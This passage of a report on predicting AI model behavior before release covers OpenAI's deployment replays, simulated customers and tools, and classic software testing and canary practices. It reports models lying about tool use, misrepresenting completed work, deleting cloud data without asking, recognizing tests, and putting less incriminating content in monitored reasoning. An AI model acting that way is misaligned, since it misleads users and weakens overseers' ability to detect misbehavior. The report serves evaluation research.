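The replay correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple. It wrongly forecast a steep fall in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. That behavior tripled instead. The five forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two were all too low, which is dangerous for a team that wants to claim a rate is below some limit.

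The researchers' main score, chosen in advance, measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true, averaged over the 20 behaviors. On this score, the replay did slightly worse than assuming no change (p = 0.66), so the result doesn't support the claim that the replay is better. The replay's forecasts were off by a smaller factor than the no-change forecasts for eight of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

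In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across 60 forecasts for three models, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound because some behaviors are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives almost the same correlation as the forecasts (0.87 compared with 0.88) and about the same median error.

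After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this removed the replay's small apparent lead over the no-change assumption. They also corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. The replay still scored better than those estimates on six of nine behaviors (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

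### Finding a behavior that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations, and their automated search found the behavior. A replay can therefore reveal a new behavior even when the old conversations contain no example of it, which testing for a fixed list of known failures can't do.

This is only one success, and the behavior was fairly common and already known to the researchers. The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. With about 700,000 conversations, the team could rule out new kinds that occur in more than about three answers per 100,000, but only if they assume that the search catches everything that appears at least ten times.

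### Why the largest misses happened

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could replay its own conversations. This let them separate environment error (an unrealistic sandbox) from prefix error (a different mix of conversations):

| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and its real rate | Model and conversations | Environment error |
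| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on its own | Model and environment | Prefix error |

The environment caused most of the largest misses. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the answers were generated with different software from the live service's. They have since addressed this, but only later forecasts can show how much the change helped.

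This is partly encouraging, because a developer has more control over its own test software than over what users will ask. The developer can also check for environment error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with that model's known rates. If the shop's current assistant makes ten false refund claims in 100,000 real answers but two in 100,000 replayed ones, the team should fix the sandbox before trusting a forecast for the new model. The check won't catch every problem, because the new model may use its tools differently.

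A model's behavior changes during deployment, which would limit the accuracy of even a perfect replay. The rate of a typical behavior varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones would have worked better.

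### Does the replay look like a test?

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and 5.1% of replayed ones, according to OpenAI. For traditional tests, including coding problems and exam questions, the figure was at least 98.9%. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as a request to create a file called solution.py.

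The written reasoning showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of alignment tests. It stated that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests. The rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

The match was much weaker in a later replay of coding work. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. Several models had produced the original work, so part of the difference may come from Astra rather than the replay. Still, the close match for GPT-5.2 in chat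 doesn't guarantee one for a newer model that uses tools.

### Agents need a world to act on

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text, but replaying an agent's work also requires the files, web pages and records it used, which will have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems isn't a good solution, because it could do the damage the test is supposed to predict.

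Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this tool simulator writes a plausible result. They gave it four aids:

- the original conversation, so that the same command can return the same result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
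- read-only access to network services

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge, also a language model, had to pick the real continuation of a task over a simulated one. Without the aids, the judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result doesn't show that the simulation produces the right rate of misbehavior. Suppose the shop's real refund tool times out in one conversation in 100 and the simulated tool never does. A judge that spots every real timeout and guesses the rest of the time will pick the simulated version as real 49.5% of the time (0.99 × 50%), the same as the figure above. If the assistant makes false refund claims only after timeouts, the replay will contain no false refund claims.

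Comparing the rates themselves is a better check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehavior were similar to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". But this was an easy case for the simulator because the same model was likely to issue many of the same commands. The original conversation helps the simulator less when a new model issues different ones.

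In the replay for GPT-6 Astra, the simulated version won 42.6% of the comparisons. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. OpenAI treats this as a signal about use inside the company, because outside customers set different tasks. The monitor that assigned the flags read the models' reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to misbehavior being harder to see.

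### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't get a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats, could be used instead. In 2023 and 2024, volunteers contributed these chats in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team had three GPT-5 models each write a new final answer for 100,000 of the conversations.

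The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not good enough to be the only basis for choosing between them.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, though the conversations predate that model by more than a year. It did much worse on six behaviors that are most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. (The average error for all kinds of misalignment was only a factor of 3.6, so the 37 must come from a different calculation,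 perhaps one in which a few extreme cases dominate.)

A likely reason is that few of the sampled conversations resemble a long job with many tools. About two thirds have no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, and without it, it is hard to tell when a model is hiding doubts. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

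### When the customers are simulated too

A replay stops after one answer, and a new service has no past conversations to replay. Many developers therefore have a language model play the customer. This lets them test whole conversations, but the simulated customer may not behave like a real one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

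The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to provide all the details at once and rarely got angry. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. When the researchers told one model how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more realistic, but it matched real customers less closely overall.

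Simulated customers don't always make an agent look too good. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and also as the simulated customer. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of people in the United States. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it managed 39% with people. Averaged over all six levels, the rates were 50% in simulation and 45% with people, so a fairly accurate average concealed large errors in both directions. (Some of this is to be expected, because the researchers judged each task's difficulty from only five runs.)

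The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulation predicted its results less accurately for the African American Vernacular English speakers. A shop that tests with one kind of simulated customer could miss a problem that affects only some of its real customers. In a separate test on all 115 shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues also found that switching the model that played the customer changed the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

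The closest test of the shop's situation comes from the digital bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an assistant that handles card deliveries. For each version, a language model applied five pass/fail checks to 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74.

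This is weak evidence because there were only four versions, and a random ranking would come at least that close one time in six. The choice of simulator seems to have mattered here too, since a simpler one ranked the best version last. The rates were less accurate than the ranking. The worst version had a failure score of 0.56 in simulation and 0.44 in real use. Real customers also wrote much less than simulated ones. In a whole conversation, 89% of real customers used at most 50 words, compared with 22% of simulated customers.

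Nubank uses the simulator to choose which versions to test in a live trial, which doesn't require predicting exact rates. It tried 29 configurations of a successor assistant in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked one for further work. In a live trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points. The trial shows that the chosen version was good, but not that Nubank's engineers would have made a worse choice without the simulator. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator. The simulated tools never connected to the bank's real systems, so the simulations didn't test for slow responses or faults in those systems.

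### What old conversations leave out

The evidence on replaying private conversations comes from one developer, which tested its own models. The chat forecasts also cover only part of how those models are used. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, the programming interface, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The shop's assistant would run through the programming interface, so the published error rates may not apply to it.

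The graders are another weak point, because the researchers use the same ones before and after release. If a grader misses half the false refunds, both the forecast and the measured rate will be half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate. People need to check a sample of the answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

Old conversations can't include uses that arise later. Suppose the shop's current assistant can only explain the refund policy, and the new one can issue refunds. In the old chats, customers who wanted their money back were sent to a person, so the prefixes end before the stage where issuing refunds creates new risks. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are weak evidence about models with major new abilities, and also mention new tools, world events and seasonal changes.

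Replay also can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Stratified sampling could improve those odds if the team knew which conversations were risky, but it wouldn't help with failures that none of the old conversations could trigger. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe harms.

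## Which practices make hidden failures appear before release?

Replayed conversations contain only situations that users have already encountered. Engineers who build databases have a similar problem, because the failures they fear most depend on rare coincidences, such as a server crashing just as the network slows down. They deliberately cause such coincidences instead of waiting for them. Some also record runs so they can repeat a failure, or test a program with the exact settings it will have in production.

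### Simulating everything around the program

FoundationDB is a database used by Apple and the data company Snowflake. Its developers built a simulator before the database itself. According to their paper, *FoundationDB*, the simulator runs a whole group of database servers inside one process. The servers run their real code, but the network, disks, clock and random numbers are simulated, and one random seed determines everything that happens. If a run loses data, an engineer can reproduce the loss by rerunning the simulator with the same seed.

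The engineer can also add logging without making the bug disappear, unlike in the earlier Heisenbug example. Simulated time doesn't depend on how long the logging takes, so events generally still happen in the same order.

Developers can't repeat a failure until it has appeared, so the simulator provokes failures by crashing machines and whole data centers, cutting network connections and corrupting data that a server had not finished saving. It can also make an operation that usually succeeds return an error, or slow down one that is usually fast. The number of servers, the settings and the faults are chosen at random for each run. The developers mark rare conditions in the code, such as a full buffer, and count how many runs reach them. If no run reaches a marked condition, they change the simulation until at least some runs do.

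When the simulated servers are idle, the simulator skips to the next event. A fault that takes 20 hours to develop might therefore appear within minutes if little happens in between.

Apple's CloudKit service has run FoundationDB for more than 500,000 disk-years (equivalent to 100,000 disks for five years) without any data corruption. If disks fail independently, the rule of three puts the corruption rate below about one in 167,000 disk-years. The developers reported this record themselves, and there is no similar database built without a simulator for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the reliability comes from the simulator.

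The main drawback is that the developers have to simulate or rewrite everything the database depends on. They created an extension of the C++ programming language to do this, and they largely avoid third-party software because the simulator can't test it. The simulator also reflects its developers' assumptions about the real world, and several bugs got through because the operating system guaranteed less than they thought. When a bug appears first in production, they almost always improve the simulator until it reproduces the bug before they start debugging.

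The simulator had also missed several bugs in one component because that component restarted whenever another one did, and restarting cleared the errors, as it had with the Patriot's clock. Tests began to fail after the developers changed the component to run continuously.

TigerBeetle, a newer database for financial transactions, also relies on deterministic simulation. The company hired Kyle Kingsbury, who runs the database testing project Jepsen, to look for problems its own tests had missed. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) reports that the database handled disk corruption exceptionally well, even when every copy of the data was damaged. But Kingsbury found seven crashes and two errors in results, one of which omitted matching records from searches with several conditions. *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (TigerBeetle, 2025) notes that this bug was in a component the company's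 randomized tests had seemed to cover well. The company has also added a deliberately nondeterministic test, which *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (TigerBeetle, 2025) presents as a further layer of defense.

The shop could build a simulator of this kind for its order database, refund tool and payment provider, since these are ordinary programs. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes checking each server's internal state as well as the database's answers. The shop could similarly compare the refund records with the conversation after every step, not just at the end.

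Batch-invariant kernels could make the model's part of the run repeatable too, but a repeatable run isn't necessarily representative. FoundationDB's developers find bugs by trying many different seeds, and they reuse a seed only to study a failure. Even with many seeds, the team can't learn from the simulator what real customers will write.

### Recording a run

An engineer can also make a failure repeatable by recording everything that influenced it. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that began at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It relies on a processor mostly doing the same thing when it gets the same inputs. While a program runs, rr records the data the program receives from the operating system, such as the contents of a file. It also records exactly when it switches between the program's threads, which are parts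 that can run at the same time. During a replay, rr gives the program the recorded contents instead of reading the file again.

O'Callahan and colleagues measured how much recording with rr slowed five tasks. Four, including a set of Firefox tests, took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long with recording on. The fifth, which compiled a program using eight parallel jobs, took almost eight times as long, because rr runs only one thread at a time. The compressed logs grew by 0.08 to 19 megabytes per second, not counting copies of files. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposes recording the browser engine Servo with less overhead by logging only the messages between threads and the order in which the threads run.

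Running one thread at a time also hides some bugs. On a modern processor, one core's changes to memory can reach another core in an unexpected order, an effect called weak memory, and rr can't reproduce failures that depend on it. *OmniLink* (2026), which uses rr to replay randomized tests of concurrent programs, reports the same limitation. More generally, rr changes a program's timing, so a bug that occurs without rr may not occur while rr is recording. O'Callahan and colleagues therefore added a "chaos mode", which randomizes the switches between threads and reproduces many more bugs.

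A full record would have helped the shop's engineer, who had a screenshot of a false refund and twenty clean reruns. It would have included the system prompt, the conversation, the model version, the sampling settings, every tool result with its timing, and every token the model produced. The engineer could then have fed the recorded tokens back in and reproduced the conversation exactly, even without deterministic serving.

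An exact replay shows what happened but not how likely it was. To estimate that, the engineer could stop the replay just before the false sentence and let the model continue 600 times. If six of the continuations contain a false refund, the chance of one from that point is about 1%. The engineer could then replace a recorded timeout with a normal reply and see whether the failures stop.

Recordings are much less useful for testing a new model. An rr recording works because the program makes the same requests each time. A new model may call the refund tool at a different moment or with a different amount, and the recording has no reply to that call. OpenAI's tool simulator makes up plausible replies to such calls, so part of its replay is a simulation. The shop would also have to keep detailed records of customers' conversations, which privacy rules may limit.

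### Searching through the possible orders

Some bugs appear only when a program's threads run in a particular order. A program with n threads and k steps can have roughly n^k possible orders, which for two threads and 1,000 steps is a number with 302 digits. Testers traditionally run such programs for days under heavy load, hoping to hit an order that triggers a bug.

*Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues) presents CHESS, a Microsoft tool that controls the order in which a program's threads execute and tries a different order on each run. It starts with orders that interrupt a running thread only a few times. For n threads that take k steps in total, the number of possible orders grows as n^k. With only c interruptions, it grows as k^c, which is far slower when c is small.

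CHESS found 27 bugs in eight systems, 25 of them previously unknown. Of those, 21 had never shown up in many months of tests under heavy load. In one case, a nightly test failed for the first time in months. CHESS reproduced the failure in just over 20 seconds, after trying 6,737 thread orders, and could then repeat it at will, so the researchers stepped through it in a debugger to find the cause. For CHESS to work, its developers had to write a layer that intercepts every function a program uses to coordinate threads, and testers have to start each run from the same state.

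In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) search at random instead, using a method called PCT (probabilistic concurrency testing). They define a bug's depth as the smallest number of ordering constraints enough to trigger it. Suppose one thread of the shop's software checks that a refund is still active and then tells the customer that it is, while another thread cancels the refund. The customer gets a false message if the cancellation comes after the check and before the message. Those are two constraints, so the bug has depth 2.

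PCT gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that is able to run. At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, it moves the running thread to a low priority. To find the shop's bug, the checking thread has to start with the higher priority (a chance of 1 in 2) and lose it right after the check (1 in 1,000 if the program has 1,000 steps). In general, the chance that one run finds a bug of depth d is at least

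1 / (n × k^(d−1))

For n = 2, k = 1,000 and d = 2, this is 1 in 2,000. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of finding the bug is then

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 6,000

For a bug of depth 3, the guaranteed chance falls to one in two million, and the number of runs rises to about six million.

This guarantee is stronger than the rule of three in an important way. After 6,000 clean ordinary runs, the rule of three says only that the program fails in fewer than 0.05% of runs under the test's conditions. After 6,000 clean PCT runs, the team has good evidence that the tested input can't trigger any particular bug of depth 2, however rarely the bad order would come up in production. (This assumes that the test would notice the failure.)

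Burckhardt and colleagues ran six programs with known bugs a million times with each method. These are the shares of runs that found the bug:

| Program | Heavy load | Random pauses | PCT | PCT's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-LU | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-Barnes | 0.7% | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Pbzip2 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
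| Dryad | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0.002% |

For three of the programs, a million runs under heavy load never triggered the bug. PCT did much better than its guaranteed minimum on those three, often because there were several ways to trigger the same bug. It fell just short of the minimum on Splash-Barnes because PCT's implementation sometimes changes priorities to stop a thread from waiting forever.

In the work-stealing queue, the researchers also tracked 168 pairs of events that could happen in a particular order. Repeated runs under heavy load kept returning to the same few orders. They covered at most about 20% of the pairs and stopped finding new ones after 8,192 runs. PCT eventually covered all 168.

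The guarantee holds only for the orders the method considers. Gao (2022), in *Probabilistic Testing for Weak Memory Concurrency*, points out that the guarantee doesn't apply to programs affected by weak memory, which can behave in ways that no simple ordering of their steps explains. Both CHESS and PCT also need someone to supply the program's input. Burckhardt and colleagues describe finding inputs that trigger bugs as an open problem outside the scope of their work, but finding such inputs is most of the difficulty in testing a language model.

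### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means breaking part of a system's environment during a test. In a Jepsen test, the tester sends requests to a group of real servers while killing processes, cutting network links or damaging files, then checks whether the answers match the documented guarantees. Jepsen has analyzed more than two dozen databases and similar systems since 2013 and found many kinds of lost, outdated and contradictory data.

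Some of these problems come from normal settings that are safe only until something breaks. Kingsbury (2025), in *NATS 2.12.1*, found that the NATS messaging system could lose data after confirming receipt, at least partly because it wrote data to disk only every two minutes. If several servers lost power together, recent messages disappeared. Jepsen's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026) describes a similar loss in a database running with its recommended settings. A test without crashes would have missed both problems, however often it was repeated.

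Jepsen found that Orkes Conductor, a program that manages sequences of tasks, could mark a job as completed without ever running it. This error closely resembles the shop's false refund, and the developers have since fixed it. In October 2026, Jepsen also fixed a major bug in one of its own checking tools, which shows why a team should test its graders as well.

Fault injection should work well for the shop's assistant, because the refund tool is ordinary software that the team can break in any way it likes. Suppose that the tool times out in one conversation in 100, and that the model then falsely confirms the refund one time in 200. The overall rate is

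1/100 × 1/200 = 1 in 20,000

If a tool times out in 1% of conversations and 0.5% of those timeouts lead to a false refund, three million conversations a year will produce about 150 false refunds. A realistic test of 1,000 conversations would include about ten timeouts and have only a 5% chance of showing a failure. If testers make the tool time out in all 1,000, they can expect about five failures and have a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

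To convert the failure rate in such a test into a production rate, the team has to know how often the real tool times out, which it can usually find in the logs of the existing service. Jepsen's reports show that a failure can occur under certain faults, but they don't estimate how often customers will experience it.

Injected faults should also look like real ones, so the model doesn't recognize them as part of a test. Copying error messages and delays from production logs would help.

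### Testing with the settings that will go live

Many software tests use default settings, while the live system uses others that can change very often. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* reports that employees and automated systems at Meta make multiple sets of changes every second at busy times.

*Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposes running a program's existing tests with the settings that are about to go live. These tests, called ctests, can reveal bugs even when the new setting is valid. In the data-processing system Hadoop, for example, turning on an authorization check exposed a bug that appeared only when someone refreshed a queue of requests.

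The researchers tried ctests on 64 real failures from five systems, using only tests that existed when users reported the failures. Ctests caught 62 of them (96.9%). A tool that checks settings without running the existing tests could have caught at most 41. The two failures that ctests missed were in code that no existing test ran.

The 96.9% detection rate probably overstates how many new failures ctests would catch. The researchers already knew which settings had caused the failures, and they had to rewrite some of the tests to catch 11 of the failures. Without the rewrites, ctests caught 51 of 64 (79.7%). In a separate experiment with 1,055 deliberately wrong settings, ctests missed 28.4%, although about a quarter of the missed settings had no visible effect because the program corrected or hid the error.

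Running all the relevant ctests took between two minutes and two hours per configuration file, depending on the system. The tests also have to run in the right environment. When Sun and colleagues tested 92 public configuration files on their own server, 85 settings failed, but 76 of them were correct in the environment they came from. Those 76 failed because the server lacked certain files or network addresses, or because the tests were written for a newer version of the program.

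The easiest of these practices to apply to a language model is to rerun the test conversations with the exact system prompt, reasoning effort, temperature, tools and host that customers will get, and to do so again whenever one of these changes.

Testing each change this way would take more time for a model than for ordinary software, though. Sun and colleagues save time by running only the tests that use the changed setting, but every answer from a model depends on its system prompt, so changing one line can affect any conversation. A team testing a model also has to run each version several times to distinguish a small drop in quality from chance. And the tests have to cover the affected behavior. Anthropic tested its instruction to write shorter answers, but at first not on the tasks where it did harm. Similarly, the two failures that ctests missed were in code that no test ran.

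### There is no list of possible conversations

CHESS and PCT can search so effectively because a program has a known number of threads and a countable number of steps. The shop could define a similar space for part of its system. Suppose that a conversation includes ten calls to tools, and that each call can go wrong in five ways: it times out, arrives late, gets rejected, runs twice or reports the wrong amount. If every call can either work or fail in one of these ways, there are 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million. But if the team considers at most two faults per conversation, the number is much smaller:

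1 + (10 × 5) + (45 × 25) = 1,176

Here 45 is the number of ways to choose two calls out of ten. Like the limit on interruptions in CHESS, this approach assumes that most failures need only one or two things to go wrong.

For a program that always behaves the same way under the same conditions, 1,176 runs would cover every case for one input. A model that samples its words may fail only occasionally, even in a case that can trigger the failure. If it fails one time in 200, each case needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, or roughly 700,000 runs in total. The team could reduce that total by starting with single faults, which need 30,000 runs, and by using fewer runs for cases where a mistake would do little harm.

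All of these runs would use the same customer messages. Nobody has a list of the messages customers might send, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can change the risk enormously. PCT's guarantee depends on a bug needing only a few constraints out of a known number of possible ones, and conversations have no equivalent count. The shop can work through the faults in its own tools systematically, but it still has to sample customer messages, where the same limits on sampling apply.

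## What do gradual releases catch that earlier tests miss?

Real customers send the most realistic messages, so software companies often give a new version a little real traffic at a time and watch for problems before releasing it to everyone. Some customers encounter faults before the team can fix them, but the team can see what people write and how the live system responds instead of guessing.

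### From copied requests to full release

The safest way to start is with shadow traffic. The new version receives copies of customers' requests, but customers see only the old version's answers. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, explains that this traffic can be representative but that the method works poorly for some systems. If both versions share a cache (a store of recent results), the new one may reuse results the old one has just stored and appear faster than it is.

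If the shadow assistant could use the shop's real refund tool, some customers would get two refunds, so the team has to give it a simulated tool. The shadow assistant also can't hold a conversation, because the customer's next message replies to the old assistant. Testing on shadow traffic is therefore much like replaying past conversations, except that the conversations are from today.

In a canary release, a small share of real traffic goes to the new version, and the team compares the results with a control group that still has the old one. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. This protects most users but makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so the team has to look at each version separately. The two versions should also run at the same time, because if one runs on Sunday and the other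 on Monday, the difference in results will mostly reflect the change of day.

A staged rollout then widens the release step by step. Monitoring continues throughout and afterwards, and if something goes wrong, a rollback restores the old version. Each practice deals with a different part of the gap between test and use:

| Practice | What it corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow traffic | An outdated or invented mix of requests | Simulated tools, and no replies from customers |
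| Canary release | Differences between the sandbox and the live service | Too few samples |
| Staged rollout | Part of the shortage of samples, and differences between regions | Very rare or slow failures |
| Monitoring | Changes in use or settings after release | Failures that nobody measures |
| Rollback | Nothing in the forecast, but it limits the harm | Harm already done |

A canary also avoids evaluation awareness. The customers and their refunds are real, so there are no artificial details that could indicate a test.

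### Results at Microsoft and Google

The most detailed results come from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where engineers start more than 300 rollouts a day. When machines begin to fail, it is often unclear which rollout is responsible, if any. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that tries to identify the cause. The system counts each fault against every update that reached the same machine shortly before, with more weight on recent updates. Similar faults from before an update count in its favor. The system also checks whether the faults occur mainly on machines that have the update. If the damage is wide enough, it stops the rollout.

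During eight months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues report 100% recall, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller problems may have got through. Of the rollouts it flagged, Gandalf stopped 99.2% before they reached production and the rest early in production. However, the stages counted as before production include Azure's "pilot" regions, which also have customers, some of whom reported a fault.

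Gandalf also evaluated more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage the cloud. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, but recall normally means the share of real problems caught, which would be 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. The higher figure is close to the share of approved deployments that turned out to be fine. One miss happened because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty component reported only generic timeouts.

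The most common problems included incompatibilities that testers could easily miss because they tried updates with the latest hardware and software, while some machines in use were older. One network update didn't account for a particular hardware revision, and machines crashed 24 to 72 hours after receiving it. Gandalf caught this because it decides quickly from the first hour of data but keeps checking for slower failures for 30 days.

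The outages that such systems prevent are harder to count, because they never happen. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, write that Google's system evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. Groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more of them, though those groups may differ in other ways. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

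A warning only helps if people act on it. One Azure team was sure that the faults Gandalf had found were unrelated to its update, and the release manager overrode the warning. Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage, and the team investigated and found the bug. Google's engineers have also ignored failed canaries and released broken software. Google's system learns what is normal for each service, so if someone keeps retrying a bad release, like rerunning a flaky test until it passes, the system can eventually treat the fault as normal.

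### What a small canary can see

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests and the new version doubles that rate. A canary of 100,000 requests can then expect two failures instead of one. The chances of each result overlap heavily:

| Failures in the canary | If the rate is unchanged | If the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 6% | 18% |
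| 4 or more | 2% | 14% |

A team that stops the release at four failures will rarely raise a false alarm, but it will miss the doubling 86% of the time. If it stops at two, it will miss the doubling 41% of the time, but it will also reject 26% of versions that are no worse than the old one.

Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, a guide based on rollouts at Microsoft, give a rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group:

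n = 16σ² / (Δ × μ)²

Here μ is the old average, σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the relative change that the team wants to detect. For a rare failure with rate p, μ is p and σ² is almost exactly p. A doubling means Δ = 1, so

n ≈ 16p / p² = 16/p

At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the rule gives 1.6 million requests per group. But it assumes that both groups vary equally, and the group with twice the failure rate varies more. Each group therefore needs about 2.4 million requests for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Even if each version got half of the shop's three million conversations a year, the team would need about 19 months to detect it.

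A canary is much better at finding common failures. With 5% of the shop's traffic, it handles about 2,900 conversations a week. If none of them contains a false refund, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the false refund rate. That limit is only three times lower than the one from the 1,000 sandboxed runs, but it applies to real customers and the live refund tool.

Microsoft's Office teams look for smaller changes as they release to larger groups. Among the first few hundred employees, they look for changes of 10% or more in basic measures such as the crash rate. Among volunteers outside the company, they can detect changes of about 3%. Xia and colleagues found significant changes in such measures in 35% of rollouts at the employee stages and in about 30% at the later stages, where most of the changes were smaller than 10%. Later stages therefore seem to reveal effects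 that the early ones are too small to detect. Some of these results will be due to chance, since the teams check many measures in each rollout.

Teams also like to check a canary while it is running, which raises the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary test limits false alarms to 5% only if the team uses it once. If they check ten times at regular intervals and stop at the first significant result, a harmless version will fail about 19% of the time. Sequential tests keep the limit however often the team checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two cases at Netflix. In one, a new version made videos slower to start, and the test detected it after 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices, and the test took 11 seconds. Netflix's previous method would have needed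 at least half an hour. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) develops a similar test for counts of events, which would suit the shop's false refunds. These methods save time when the effect is large and data arrives quickly, but they still need enough failures to detect a problem.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. On July 19, 2024, it sent out an update that crashed millions of computers around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). The update was only a file of patterns for recognizing attacks, not a new program.

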